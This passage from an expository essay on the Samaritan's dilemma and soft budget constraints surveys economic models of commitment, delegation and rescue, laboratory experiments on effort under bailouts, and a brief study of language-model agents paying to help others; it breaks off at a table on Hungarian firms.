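A richer overseer does not always make things worse. If the overseer had only 12, the competitor would do best to spend 15, save 15 and receive no help. If the overseer had 60, the competitor would spend its 30 and the overseer would split its 60 equally, leaving each with 30, which is what the overseer would have chosen. But if the competitor could borrow against the help it expects, it would spend 45 now and leave only 22.5 for each later. Lenders have good reason to offer such loans when they expect a rescue.

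### The rotten kid theorem

In 1974 the economist Gary Becker came to almost the opposite conclusion. His rotten kid theorem holds that a selfish child will act in the interest of the whole family if a caring parent distributes money afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent has 80 and a child has 20, and that the parent will even out their incomes. The child can gain 10 by doing something that costs the parent 20. If the child refrains, the family has 100 and each gets 50, but if the child goes ahead, the family has 90 and each gets 45, so the child refrains out of self-interest.

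Becker's result depends on the parent giving the money after the child acts. If the parent hands over 30 at the start, both have 50, and the child can then take the extra 10 and finish with 60, leaving the parent with 30. Becker did not discuss the order of moves. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out the problem by citing King Lear, who gives his daughters everything too early.

Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, writes the general case as follows. The child chooses an action $x$, which gives the parent an income of $b_0(x)$ and the child an income of $b_1(x)$, and the parent then makes a transfer $y$. The child's final income is $b_1(x)+y$. At the child's best choice, the transfer changes by exactly as much as the parent's own income does, so the child stops where

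$$b_0'(x)+b_1'(x)=0.$$

The same condition maximises total family income. The child takes full account of the harm to the parent because the harm reduces the transfer. Becker recognised that this holds only if the parent gives the child more when the family as a whole is richer.

### Whether the overseer should move first or last

Buchanan's passive Samaritan should move first, while Becker's parent should move last. Dijkstra worked out exactly when each piece of advice is right, in a model with one altruist and any number of selfish agents:

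- An altruist who moves first can get the best outcome by its own standards if and only if, at the margin, a selfish agent's action has no net effect on anyone else.
- An altruist who moves last can get it if and only if selfish agents cannot manipulate the price of their own payoffs, meaning how much the altruist must give up to make an agent slightly better off.

In the family example, giving the child one more unit of income always costs the parent one unit, whatever the child has done. In the 30-and-30 example, a competitor that has spent nearly everything benefits far more from the next unit than one that has saved. Spending early therefore makes each unit of help do more good, and the overseer responds by helping more. The competitor's spending affects nobody else unless the overseer reacts, so a fixed promise made in advance works perfectly if the competitor believes it.

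Managed competition looks more like the Samaritan's case than the family's, because competitors choose how hard to work and care about more than money. Suppose an overseer holds 40 and a competitor earns 20 without much effort or 40 with effort. Again, both value money by its logarithm, and the effort lowers the competitor's utility by 0.35. The overseer cares equally about both. If it shares money out afterwards, each ends up with 30 if the competitor slacks and 40 if it works. Working gains the competitor $\ln(40/30)\approx 0.29$, which is less than 0.35, so it slacks. The overseer would have preferred it to work, because their combined gain is about 0.58, which is more than 0.35. If the overseer could rule out any transfer beforehand, working would gain the competitor $\ln(40/20)\approx 0.69$, and it would work.

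Where effort matters most, managed competition resembles the Samaritan's dilemma, and the overseer should settle its terms in advance. The resemblance is only partial, because competitors also affect one another. One may pollute a rival's water or make a discovery that everyone can use, and if transfers are fixed in advance, it has no reason to take these effects into account. Dijkstra allows a first mover to pay for behaviour that benefits others, which can deal with some of these effects if the overseer can observe them. For decisions that are purely about money, evening out incomes afterwards could work better. But competitors would then gain nothing from beating one another, so the rotten kid theorem offers a way to get cooperation rather than preserve competition.

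Dijkstra shows that, under the conditions of the Samaritan's dilemma, a government that maximises welfare reaches the best outcome only if it can commit itself. If those conditions fail, commitment does not produce the best outcome, and the government may do better by keeping its freedom to respond. The model covers a single round in which everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Dijkstra identifies when the best outcome is attainable, but not how much an overseer loses when it isn't.

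### The revival of 2025–2026

The Independent Review marked the fiftieth anniversary of Buchanan's essay in 2025 with a reprint and a symposium. Most of what followed concerned institutions. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, examine two of Buchanan's recommendations: an ethic of individual responsibility, and institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare programmes. These institutions are meant for people who would find it too painful to refuse someone themselves.

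Coyne, Hall and Alshamy (2026) give a reason to doubt that an institution will be stricter than a person. Their article, *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers*, appeared in a *Public Choice* symposium on the dysfunctional effects of altruism, published in January 2026 with an introduction by Marciano. They apply Buchanan's model to the governmental and private organisations that distribute foreign aid, and argue that institutional commitments to transfer resources have perverse effects of their own. In their working paper, *Bureaucratic Altruism in International Transfers*, they replace the single recipient with many different people and conclude that the harm to recipients goes beyond a loss of self-reliance. An overseer with many competitors is closer to this case than to Buchanan's original pair. Both papers argue from a model and do not measure how often impersonal institutions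 fail to refuse help.

In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) give a reason to doubt that the overseer's problem would disappear if the competitors were altruistic too. They consider a planner who must design rules that lead to the right outcomes whatever people's preferences turn out to be. In their version of altruism, everyone else acts together to do the best they can for each person, given that person's own choice. With selfish people, the planner can achieve every goal that is achievable with these altruists, plus some that are not. If people may rank the outcomes in any order without ties, the only efficient rules that work for the altruists make one fixed person a dictator.

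People who protect one another's interests make it harder for the planner to find out what each of them wants. The result depends on this particular kind of altruism and on a demanding standard, under which the rules must produce all the right outcomes and no others. Savva and colleagues note that results have been mostly positive in models that use a weaker standard and assume people place some value on others' welfare. In one of these models, more altruism brings the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level.

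## Models of what makes a refusal believable

A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. But once people have built there, its best course is to put up dams, and people who foresee this will build. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses this example to show that a policy can be the best one when a government announces it but no longer be the best once people have acted. Economists call this time inconsistency. The rescuer's commitment problem is one case of it, in which the second payment corresponds to the dams.

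One remedy is to set a rule in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a rule against flood relief under any circumstances, and explains that a rule can also prescribe different responses to different events. But a rescuer that can write a rule can usually rewrite it, and will most want to do so after a flood. Economists have therefore looked for arrangements that make the rescuer prefer to refuse when asked for help, or that remove its power to decide.

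### Soft rescuers and grasping rulers

Time inconsistency can also tempt a government to take too much. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government promises patents to encourage inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. Qian and Weingast (1997), in *Federalism as a Commitment to Preserving Market Incentives*, argue that a state has to promise believably both that it won't take the gains from success and that it won't bail out failure.

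The state's promise not to exploit winners and its promise not to rescue losers need different safeguards, because different people object when the state breaks them. An inventor who loses a patent can go to court or move abroad, but homeowners facing a flood don't sue to stop a dam that would protect them. Similarly, in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a contract that forbids a second loan has little effect because the lender and the manager both want to cancel it when the time comes to enforce it. Courts can therefore do much less to enforce the second promise than the first.

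A rescuer with little money can refuse more believably, but a ruler with little money is more tempted to seize what the winners have earned.

### Lenders who cannot see each other's work

An invented example shows how splitting capital among many lenders hardens budgets in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. A lender has already spent 1 on a poor project, which needs another 1 to finish and returns nothing if liquidated. If finished, it returns 3 with probability $a$ and otherwise nothing. The first lender can raise $a$ by monitoring the manager closely, at a cost of $1.5a^2$.

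A single lender with money to spare chooses $a$ to maximise $3a-1.5a^2$. The best choice is $a=1$, which leaves 1.5 after the cost of monitoring. That is more than the further outlay of 1, so the lender rescues the project, even though it loses 0.5 on the two outlays combined.

Now suppose the first lender has no money left, and an outsider who cannot observe the monitoring must lend the second 1. If the outsider expects success with probability $\hat a$, it has to ask for $1/\hat a$ on success in order to break even. The first lender keeps only $3-1/\hat a$, so it monitors less, up to the point where $3a=3-1/\hat a$. The outsider can work this out, and each time it lowers its expectation it has to ask for more:

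| Chance of success the outsider expects | Repayment it asks for | Left for the first lender on success | Chance of success that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For the loan to break even, the outsider's expectation has to be correct. Setting $\hat a=a$ gives

$$3a^2-3a+1=0,$$

which has no real solution. Whatever repayment the outsider asks for, the most it can expect to get back is 0.75, so it does not lend. The manager foresees this and never applies.

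The lenders must have separate information as well as separate assets. If both were offices of one bank, the second could inspect the first's monitoring and pay for it accordingly, and the rescue would go ahead. Dewatripont and Maskin admit that they idealise how well information flows inside a hierarchy, but they expect it to flow better there than between rival banks. A lender's spare cash also matters more than its size. A huge bank that has lent out everything can be nearly as strict as a small one.

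In their model, lenders become strict without anybody planning it. Small lenders attract only good managers because bad ones know they won't get a second loan. Small lenders can therefore offer better terms than large lenders and drive them out of the market.

Maskin and Xu describe other ways that having several backers obstructs a rescue. In a model by Huang and Xu, two backers each have private information about how to repair a failing project, and each would gain from a different repair plan. No arrangement can both make them report that information truthfully and choose the better plan, so they may do better to liquidate. In another model, two banks bargain for so long that the rescue stops being worthwhile.

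Splitting the money between two lenders does not always make a refusal believable. Suppose the project returns only 2.2 on success, but monitoring costs just $0.5a^2$. The outsider can now safely ask for 1, because the first lender still gains by monitoring fully. The rescue goes ahead, although outlays total 2 and the project returns only 1.7 after monitoring costs.

### What strict lenders cost

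Dispersed lending also prevents the excellent but slow projects that Dewatripont and Maskin added to their model. Suppose that in this example these projects return 3 without monitoring, a profit of 1 after both outlays. An outsider will then lend only if at least about a third of the unfinished projects are excellent. If good managers expect refusal, they choose quick projects instead, and none of the unfinished projects are excellent.

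A large, patient bank cannot easily break this pattern by itself, because it would attract every manager with a poor project but only its share of the good managers. Dewatripont and Maskin think it might have to be big enough to take on a large fraction of all managers before the good ones would risk a slow project. They suggest that British and American finance may have been stuck in the short-term pattern, while German and Japanese firms had long relationships with large banks. The comparison fits their model, but they call the model highly stylised, and those countries differed in many other ways.

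Profit-seeking lenders also ignore how much the manager benefits from completing a project. They may therefore refuse slow projects that would be worth doing if everyone's benefits counted, and a benevolent overseer would mind this more than a bank would.

### Competitors who can be replaced

In the earlier monopoly example, a firm could earn 2 by cutting its costs but got 3 by staying unprofitable and bargaining for a subsidy. Segal (1998) finds in *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint* that the loss from such behaviour can be many times the ordinary harm of monopoly prices. The firm has bargaining power because nobody else can supply what it makes.

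Suppose instead that there are two identical firms and society needs only one. If neither cuts its costs, the government rescues one of them, say by lot. Waiting for the subsidy gives a firm an even chance of 3, worth 1.5 on average, so it would do better to cut its costs and earn a certain 2. At least one firm therefore does, and the government has no reason to subsidise the other. If a rescued firm could bargain for more and end up with 7, it would take four firms to make waiting worse than cutting costs, since a quarter of 7 is 1.75.

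Segal finds that competition can harden budget constraints in industries where free entry is socially excessive, so society gets this discipline at the expense of supporting more firms than it needs. A ceiling on the firm's prices, though it appears to protect customers, may make this worse by raising the number of firms required. If a ceiling cut an efficient firm's profit from 2 to 1 and changed nothing else, it would take four firms, rather than two, to make waiting for the original subsidy unattractive.

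This seems to conflict with Maskin and Xu's view that competition among state firms cannot harden their budgets while they all depend on one source of finance. The two models concern different assets. Rival bakers can supply the bread that a closed bakery would have sold, but building another bridge elsewhere does not finish a half-built one. Maskin treats the two models as complementary and concludes that a centralised economy may need thorough reform to solve the problem.

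Competitors that could be replaced individually can also become irreplaceable if they fail together. Maskin and Xu report a model by Mitchell in which banks keep renewing bad loans because they expect other banks to do the same, and the government cannot afford to close them all. In Perotti's model, trying to be strict makes this worse. When banks tighten credit, firms that have not restructured sell to customers who cannot pay, and debts build up between firms. Once enough firms are close to insolvency, even those that could have restructured prefer to gamble on a general bailout.

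Segal's argument also assumes that the government wants the product and does not mind who makes it. An overseer that cares about the people in every failing firm has a reason to rescue the second firm even when the first supplies everything customers need.

### Other uses for the money

A refusal is easier to believe when the money has a better use. In the model by Berglof and Roland (1998), old projects compete with new ones for a bank's limited funds. In the earlier example of a poor project, a benevolent rescuer got 0.6 from a rescue and 0.1 from liquidation. Suppose the rescuer has only 1 left to spend, so that liquidating the old project lets it fund a new one. As before, half of all potential projects are good and worth 1.0, and the other half are poor and worth −0.4.

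If managers expect refusal, only good managers apply. Liquidating the old project and funding a newcomer is then worth 1.1, more than the 0.6 from a rescue, so the rescuer refuses. If managers expect rescue, all of them apply, and the average newcomer is worth 0.3. Liquidation plus a newcomer is then worth only 0.4, so the rescuer pays for the old project. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so two rescuers with the same budget and aims could behave in opposite ways.

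Refusing more funding ends old projects that would have been worth finishing, while continuing to fund them crowds out newcomers. Berglof and Roland (1997) use a similar model to explain why soft budget constraints could exist alongside credit crunches in post-socialist economies.

All this depends on a limited budget. A regulator can make funds somewhat scarcer for the banks it supervises. For example, Maskin and Xu describe a proposal by Faure-Grimaud and Rochet to raise capital requirements, which would make funds more expensive and second loans less attractive. A rescuer that sets its own budget would have to impose the same limit on itself.

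In Qian and Roland's *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint* (1997), scarcity comes from rivalry between regional governments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regional government can spend 1 on either rescuing a firm, which is worth 1.2 to its residents, or building a road, which is worth 1.1. The road would also draw investment worth 0.3 away from neighbouring regions. A national government that cared about everyone would ignore the 0.3, since one region's gain is another's loss, and rescue the firm. The regional government counts the 0.3, so it values the road at 1.4 and refuses the rescue. A manager who expects that refusal has a reason to restructure the firm before it fails.

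Competing regions build too many roads, partly to take investment from their neighbours. This competition makes refusing a rescue believable only if capital can move, regional governments care only about their own residents, and the centre won't top up their budgets. If the centre does top them up, the regions themselves have soft budget constraints and can afford both the road and the rescue. Qian and Roland also find that when regions control spending but a central authority controls the money supply, the conflict of interest between them can harden budgets further, because a region cannot print the money for a rescue.

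### Someone who cares less

Schmidtchen thought that the Samaritan should hand the decision to an agent. The best-known version of this idea comes from monetary policy. A government that wants more jobs is tempted to create more inflation than workers allowed for when they agreed their wages. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. But such a banker lets employment swing too much after large shocks, so the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

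A similar argument applies to rescues. In the earlier example of the poor project, suppose an official counts money in full but gives only a weight $w$ to the benefits of the manager and everyone else. The official gets $0.1+0.5w$ from a rescue and $0.3-0.2w$ from liquidation, so the official refuses a rescue if $w$ is below about 0.29. A fully benevolent overseer could appoint an official with a weight of 0.25, and managers with poor projects would then stay away.

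An official with a weight of zero, who has no concern for others, would also refuse the poor projects, but would do more damage by refusing some worthwhile rescues too. Suppose an accident leaves a sound project in need of a second outlay of 1, with 1.2 still to come back and everything else unchanged. Refusing would deter nobody, because nobody could have foreseen the accident. The official with a weight of 0.25 gets 0.325 from the rescue and 0.25 from liquidation, and so pays for the rescue. The official with a weight of zero gets 0.2 from the rescue and 0.3 from liquidation, and so refuses. The overseer would therefore want the most caring official who will still refuse the poor projects, much as Rogoff's ideal central banker does not care only about inflation.

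An overseer who delegates refusals to an official may still be able to overrule that official. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that referees raised this objection to the original paper, arguing that a central bank's independence was superficial and that a government could remove it whenever convenient. Rogoff answers that an institution creates frictions and barriers to interference, which can be enough. Few countries had independent central banks in 1985. As they spread, inflation fell almost everywhere, and Rogoff thinks the timing in different countries shows that independence played the largest part, ahead of cheap Chinese imports and computers. This supports delegation, but inflation is one published number, and a central banker does not have to tell a particular person that their life's work will be shut down. Rogoff also warns that politicians on the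 left and the right have been trying to take back control.

Delegation and fixed rules both involve a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. Rogoff thinks this would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that made the demand for money unstable. One compromise is an escape clause, which suspends the rule after a shock above a stated size. For rescues, the trigger would have to be something that competitors cannot cause themselves, such as an earthquake, because a trigger based on the number of failing firms would give firms a reason to fail together.

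A delegate may also have interests of its own. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Aghion, Bolton and Fries in which bank managers hide losses by renewing bad loans if they expect to lose their jobs when their bank needs rescuing. Being tough on the banks then softens the budget constraints of the firms that borrow from them.

### Choosing not to know

An overseer that learns why a competitor failed may find a good reason to forgive it. Crémer (1995) showed in *Arm's Length Relationships* that easier access to information about someone's performance can make threats harder to carry out and so weaken incentives.

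Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all competitors are able. An able competitor succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it tries hard and 50 per cent if it does not, while a weak one succeeds 30 per cent of the time either way. Keeping an able competitor for another round is worth 10 to the overseer, keeping a weak one is worth 4, and bringing in a newcomer is worth 7.

An overseer that sees only success or failure, and expects able competitors to try, will conclude that someone who failed has a one in eight chance of being able. Keeping that competitor is worth 4.75 on average, so the overseer prefers the newcomer, and its threat to replace those who fail is believable. If the overseer can easily find out who is able, it will keep every able competitor whatever the result, so they have no reason to try hard.

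The overseer's ignorance weakens the selection effect of failure but strengthens its incentive effect. The uninformed overseer replaces some able competitors who were unlucky and keeps some weak ones who were lucky, so the average value of the next round falls from 8.5 to 7.9. But able competitors succeed more often, which adds 0.2 successes per competitor. If we don't count their effort as a loss, ignorance is better overall when a success is worth more than 3.

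Maskin and Xu describe a related model by Faure-Grimaud in which a stock market does harm. The regulator learns from share prices which projects are likely to fail, so it steps in early and managers stop making an effort. Schmidt argues that privatisation can help because the government then knows less about a firm's costs, and Mitchell suggests that a government may want to monitor banks less closely. Crémer later showed, in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen people's incentives to reveal what they privately know.

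Ignorance makes a refusal believable only if the overseer cannot easily investigate after a failure, which is when it will most want to. Ignorance also doesn't help when a rescue is worth paying for whatever caused the failure, as in Schaffer's model of the lazy manager.

### Reputation and chance

Maskin complained that the models assume reputation fails without explaining why. With the figures used so far, reputation could easily succeed. A benevolent rescuer loses 0.5 by refusing a poor project. If managers then believe that it will always refuse, the average value of a potential project rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The rescuer recovers its loss in two and a half years with one potential project a year, or in three months with ten. Large, long-lived rescuers should therefore find it easier to build a reputation than small ones do.

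The calculation assumes that managers treat one refusal as proof of more to come and one rescue as the end of the rescuer's reputation, but they may not. If they expect rescue whatever happened last time, the rescuer loses 0.5 by refusing and gains nothing, so it might as well pay. After a rescue, the rescuer can call the case an exception and ask everyone to start again, and a rescuer that can always do this has little to lose by giving in. Managers also make honest mistakes. Each time the rescuer refuses a manager who sincerely thought a poor project was good, the loss cancels the gain from two and a half other potential projects.

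Unpredictable rescue seems easier to sustain, because the rescuer does not have to refuse everyone. In the earlier example, managers with poor projects stayed away once the chance of rescue fell below 40 per cent. Central bankers call deliberate vagueness about rescues constructive ambiguity. But vagueness does little to deter managers if the rescuer usually pays, because they can see how often it does. Maskin and Xu cite a sample of 104 failing banks, collected by Goodhart and Schoenmaker, in which 73 were rescued.

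The rescuer could draw lots to keep the rate low, but each refusal would still leave it 0.5 worse off, so something else would have to enforce the lottery. A lottery also treats identical competitors differently, and managers who overestimate their luck will apply anyway.

### Which devices need a second power

A second independent power here means a body whose money and decisions the rescuer cannot take over.

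| Device | Main cost | What it presupposes | Could a single authority build it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed lenders | Good but slow projects die | Lenders that do not share money or information | No |
| Many replaceable competitors | More firms than society needs | The rescuer values the product, not the producers, and few fail at once | Yes |
| Better newcomers | Old projects worth finishing die | A budget the rescuer cannot enlarge | Only if something outside its control limits its budget |
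| Regions competing for capital | Too much spending to attract investors | Mobile capital and regional budgets that the centre will not top up | No |
| A decision-maker who cares less | Some deserving cases get no help | The authority leaves the decision alone | It can appoint one, but needs an outside check or a costly procedure to stop it interfering |
| Deliberate ignorance | Worse selection | Finding out later is difficult | Yes, if it cannot easily undo the arrangement |
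| Reputation | Losses on every refusal, including honest mistakes | Many future applicants who watch and remember | Yes |
| Unpredictable rescue | Unequal treatment of identical cases | The rescuer abides by the draw | It can draw the lots, but needs something else to enforce them |

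## Laboratory experiments on rescue and effort

Making refusals believable has drawbacks, and is worthwhile only if competitors would slack off when they expect a rescue. Most of the models assume they would. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by offering people help on known terms and measuring how hard they still try to avoid failing. People in these experiments have often tried harder than would be expected from self-interest, although in one experiment the extra effort declined noticeably within ten rounds.

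### Sharing losses in a group

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, tested 112 undergraduates in Magdeburg, Germany, to see how careful people are when others share their losses. In each of ten rounds, a student had 150 cents and might lose 100. The student could spend up to 50 cents on prevention, and each cent spent cut the chance of the loss by two percentage points.

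Under full liability, students bore their own losses. Each cent spent on prevention saved two cents on average, so students could expect to earn the most by spending all 50. In the safety-net game, groups of four shared all their losses equally. Each cent still saved the group two cents on average, but the student who spent it got back only half a cent. Students who cared only about their own money would therefore spend nothing.

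| | Full liability | Safety net |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spending, as a share of the 50 cents | 100% | 0% |
| Actual average spending | 88% | 57% |
| Predicted earnings per round | 100 cents | 50 cents |
| Expected earnings at the actual average | 94 cents | 78 cents |

The safety net cost each student about 16 cents a round, while theory predicted 50 cents. Students who had just suffered a loss tended to spend more on prevention in the next round, even though the group had paid three quarters of the loss. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer call this a social responsibility effect.

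This sense of responsibility weakened over time. In the first round of the safety-net game, 10 per cent of students spent nothing, and by the last round nearly 30 per cent did. The share who spent the full 50 cents fell from 33 to 11 per cent. Spending did not fall under full liability, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. Students spent less after the others in their group suffered losses, although they could not tell whether carelessness or bad luck was to blame. Competitors who see rivals rescued might react in the same way, so a run of bad luck alone could start a decline in effort. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer compare this gradual decline in spending with the behaviour of American savings banks, whose extra risk-taking also emerged only some years after they gained deposit insurance.

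### Gratitude to a helper

In *How social preferences provide effort incentives in situations of financial support*, Knoller, Neuß and Peter (2021) studied help that another person gives voluntarily, whereas the rules of the safety-net game shared losses automatically. They gave 54 people in Munich 5 euros each and a lottery ticket that paid either 10 euros or nothing. A player could spend some or all of the 5 euros to raise the chance of winning from 10 per cent to as much as 90 per cent. Each player also had an anonymous partner with 20 euros, who decided how much, up to 10 euros, to give the player if the ticket lost. The player learned this amount before deciding what to spend.

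Another 54 people played the same lottery without a partner. The researchers copied the amounts of help from the first group and added them to what these players would receive if they lost, so both groups had the same financial incentives. A player who cared only about expected earnings would spend at least 4 euros if promised no help, but only 60 cents if promised 5 euros.

In each group, 39 players stood to receive some help. Those without a partner spent less the more help they stood to receive (correlation −0.56). Among those with a partner, spending and help were almost unrelated (correlation 0.008). Players with a partner also spent more on average, 3.03 euros against 2.50, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was widest among players promised at least 3 euros, who spent 2.79 euros with a partner and 1.95 without.

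This result doesn't rule out an effect of generous voluntary help on effort. Players whose partners promised less than 3 euros spent 3.46 euros on average, compared with 2.79 euros for those promised 3 or more. With so few players, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of about −0.3.

Knoller and colleagues think the players were returning a kindness. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Bixter and Luhmann, in which people took more risks when others were forced to share their losses. If players cared about whoever had to pay, they should have taken fewer risks in both experiments. Comparing two experiments with different tasks is weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, gratitude and commitment may be hard to combine. A rule that fixes in advance who gets rescued makes the rescuer's behaviour predictable, but removes the free choice for which people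 are grateful. The partners in Munich also paid out of their own small budgets, and people may feel less need to spare a rescuer who would hardly notice the expense.

Goodwill between strangers can also be weak. In *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018), 754 people played a game about wages and effort. When effort was hidden and the two sides could not tie pay to the outcome, most workers chose low effort. When the two sides could talk, they agreed on higher wages, and effort rose substantially.

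### Shame at needing help

People might also keep trying because they would be ashamed to need a rescue. *Do informal transfers induce lower efforts?* (Alger, Juarez and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 536 people in 16 villages in rural Mexico. Players had one minute to thread nuts onto bolts, and each finished nut added 10 percentage points to their chance of winning a bonus. In some rounds, players who missed the bonus got nothing extra, while in others, players in the recipient role who missed it got a transfer from better-off villagers. The transfer was worth a third of the bonus in half the villages and the whole bonus in the rest. The researchers imposed these transfers, and nobody could see how hard anyone else had worked.

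When the transfer replaced the whole bonus, recipients ended up with the same money whether they succeeded or failed, but they did not work less. It made no clear difference whether the money came from one villager or from a pool. Players in the donor role, who had to give away some or all of their bonus if they succeeded, did not work less either. Their behavior goes against the earlier example in which good managers stop trying once they have to pay for the losers.

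Recipients may have kept working because they disliked receiving a transfer, regardless of what it cost the donor. Alger and colleagues call this dislike shame, and find that a model that includes it fits the results better than concern for the donors does. Such concern cannot fully explain the results, because the donors were richer and the money mattered less to them than to the recipients. Gratitude for a voluntary gift would not explain them either, because the transfers were compulsory.

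A simpler explanation is that threading nuts for a minute is not much of a burden, so people did their best whatever the reward. In half the villages, players also had a round with a smaller reward for success and no transfers, and they worked about as hard as in the ordinary round. If a smaller reward alone didn't reduce effort, we can't conclude much from finding that a transfer didn't either. Practice also complicates the comparison, because the rounds with transfers always came after the first rounds without them. The researchers corrected for this, but one of their two methods assumes that players improved at a steady rate.

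Embarrassment can also stop people from taking help they ought to take. Davis and Korenok (2022), in *Policy experiments and financial regulation*, review an experiment by Armantier and Holt in which six players acted as banks and six as investors. Banks that were short of cash could borrow cheaply from the central bank or pay more to borrow secretly elsewhere. Investors sometimes found out which banks had borrowed from the central bank, and took this as a sign of insolvency. They funded only 4 per cent of the banks they knew had done so, compared with 84 per cent of the others.

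As a result, only 22 per cent of sound banks that were short of cash took the cheap loan, compared with 18 per cent of insolvent banks, so the stigma discouraged both kinds about equally. The players were worried about losing investors rather than ashamed, and an organisation may well be reluctant to ask for a rescue for the same reason.

Halving the fee for the cheap loan made no significant difference. Armantier and Holt then made one randomly chosen bank borrow from the central bank each round, whether or not it needed the money. Investors could no longer infer much from a loan, and 78 per cent of the sound banks that were short of cash borrowed, as did 71 per cent of the insolvent ones. In a further test, borrowing stayed high even after the researchers dropped the requirement. The stigma of borrowing may therefore fade once rescues become routine, so a rescuer who can never refuse should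 not rely on it to keep competitors careful.

### A rescuer who decides last

In the experiments on gratitude and shame, players knew the terms of the help before they chose their effort, and nobody could change those terms afterwards. The Munich partners were therefore like a Samaritan who moves first and always keeps a promise. The Samaritan's dilemma that Buchanan described is more serious when the helper can see the recipient's effort before deciding whether to help.

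Deck and Reyes (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Moral Hazard in Costly Investments*, studied a game in which the rescuer moves last. They based it on Morris and Shin's *Catalytic Finance*, which models rescues by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a lender to countries in financial crisis. In their description, the first player represents an indebted country and chooses how much to spend on painful reforms. The second player represents the IMF, sees this choice and decides how much support to add. Luck also affects whether the country stays solvent, and both players gain if it does.

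A rescue can either weaken or strengthen the country's effort in this game. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring luck, that solvency is worth 8 to each player and each unit of reform or support costs 1. If solvency takes 6 units, a country on its own would supply all 6, but a country that expects the IMF to step in supplies none, because the IMF will supply 6 to gain 8. If solvency takes 10 units, a country on its own would supply none, since 10 is more than 8. But the IMF would be willing to add almost 8, so the country supplies a little over 2. Morris and Shin's model likewise implies that bailouts sometimes create moral hazard and sometimes encourage governments to take preventive action.

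The experiment resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People often reject unfair proposals even though it costs them money. If rescuers behaved the same way, they would punish first players who did too little, and the threat of refusal would be believable. But Deck and Reyes found that players, especially those who moved second, frequently followed their own material interests.

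This supports the models' assumption that rescuers take the first player's choice as given and consider only what can still be gained. It also suggests that rescuers find it hard to show what Buchanan called strategic courage in refusing help. The rescuer in this game cannot commit in advance to refusing, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a commitment device would help.

### AI agents that pay to help

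*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested language models on a related choice, in which an agent can make a hidden effort that mainly benefits another agent. In one version of the game, a model could keep 0.35 points for itself or spend points to discover a hidden danger in another agent's task. The discovery was worth 1 point to the team, and the model received a stated share of that point. If the discovery took 0.10 points, helping meant giving up 0.45 in total, so a model maximising only its own score would help only if its share was above 45 per cent.

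OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like this. It always helped when its share was slightly larger than necessary and never helped when that share was slightly too small. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of the decisions in which helping lowered its own score, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46 per cent. All three models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so confusion does not explain the difference.

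Fable 5's helpfulness depended heavily on the setting. In this version, the other agent followed a script that guaranteed the help would work. When both agents were free to choose, Fable 5 helped in 56 per cent of cases if helping had no direct cost, but in only 6 per cent if it cost 0.15. No agent in Malenfant's game fails and is then bailed out, so the game tests willingness to make an effort for others rather than the response to a rescue. Still, the results suggest that an overseer of AI competitors could not assume that every agent needs a private reward to make an effort, or that an agent that makes an effort without a reward in one setting will do so in another.

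### From people to organisations

The students in Magdeburg could spend at most 50 cents a round on prevention, so acting responsibly cost them little. A manager may have to give up a large bonus or dismiss colleagues to avoid needing a rescue. Knoller and colleagues cite evidence that raising the stakes changes social behaviour only a little and that students are, if anything, slightly more selfish than other people, so using students may not exaggerate goodwill. But a laboratory experiment cannot put a firm's survival at stake, and a student deciding alone is a poor guide to how a board that answers to owners and staff would act.

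The experiments were also short. The Munich players made one decision, and the Mexican villagers worked for a minute at a time. The decline over ten rounds in Magdeburg suggests that goodwill might not last through years of rescues. But longer relationships could also strengthen goodwill, since a rescuer and a competitor who deal with each other repeatedly have more chances to talk and return favours.

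Individuals feel gratitude and shame, but organisations replace their staff, so a new director may expect the same rescues as the last one without feeling grateful for them. A director who would be ashamed to ask for personal help may feel proud of winning a subsidy that saves a thousand jobs. Managers who feel no shame may also be better at getting rescue money and so end up running more organisations. The experiments cannot detect this selection because the researchers assigned the roles.

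None of these experiments had competitors try to survive under a rescuer who could close the worst of them. They show that people may work hard without the fear of being closed, which is evidence about the incentive effect of failure but not about its selection effect.

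## Industries in which losers are kept alive

In the late 1970s the Hungarian state could close any of the roughly 1,600 firms it owned, and it had full accounts from each. In *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, Kornai and Matits (1984) used the accounts from 1975 to 1980 to find out whether making a loss changed what happened to a firm.

### Hungarian firms whose losses vanished

Kornai and his colleague Ágnes Matits first calculated each firm's "original profit", meaning what it would have earned in a given year if the state had neither taxed nor subsidised it. They then put the taxes and subsidies back in stages. The figures for 1980 were:

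| | Original profit | Profit in the official accounts | Profit after all redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
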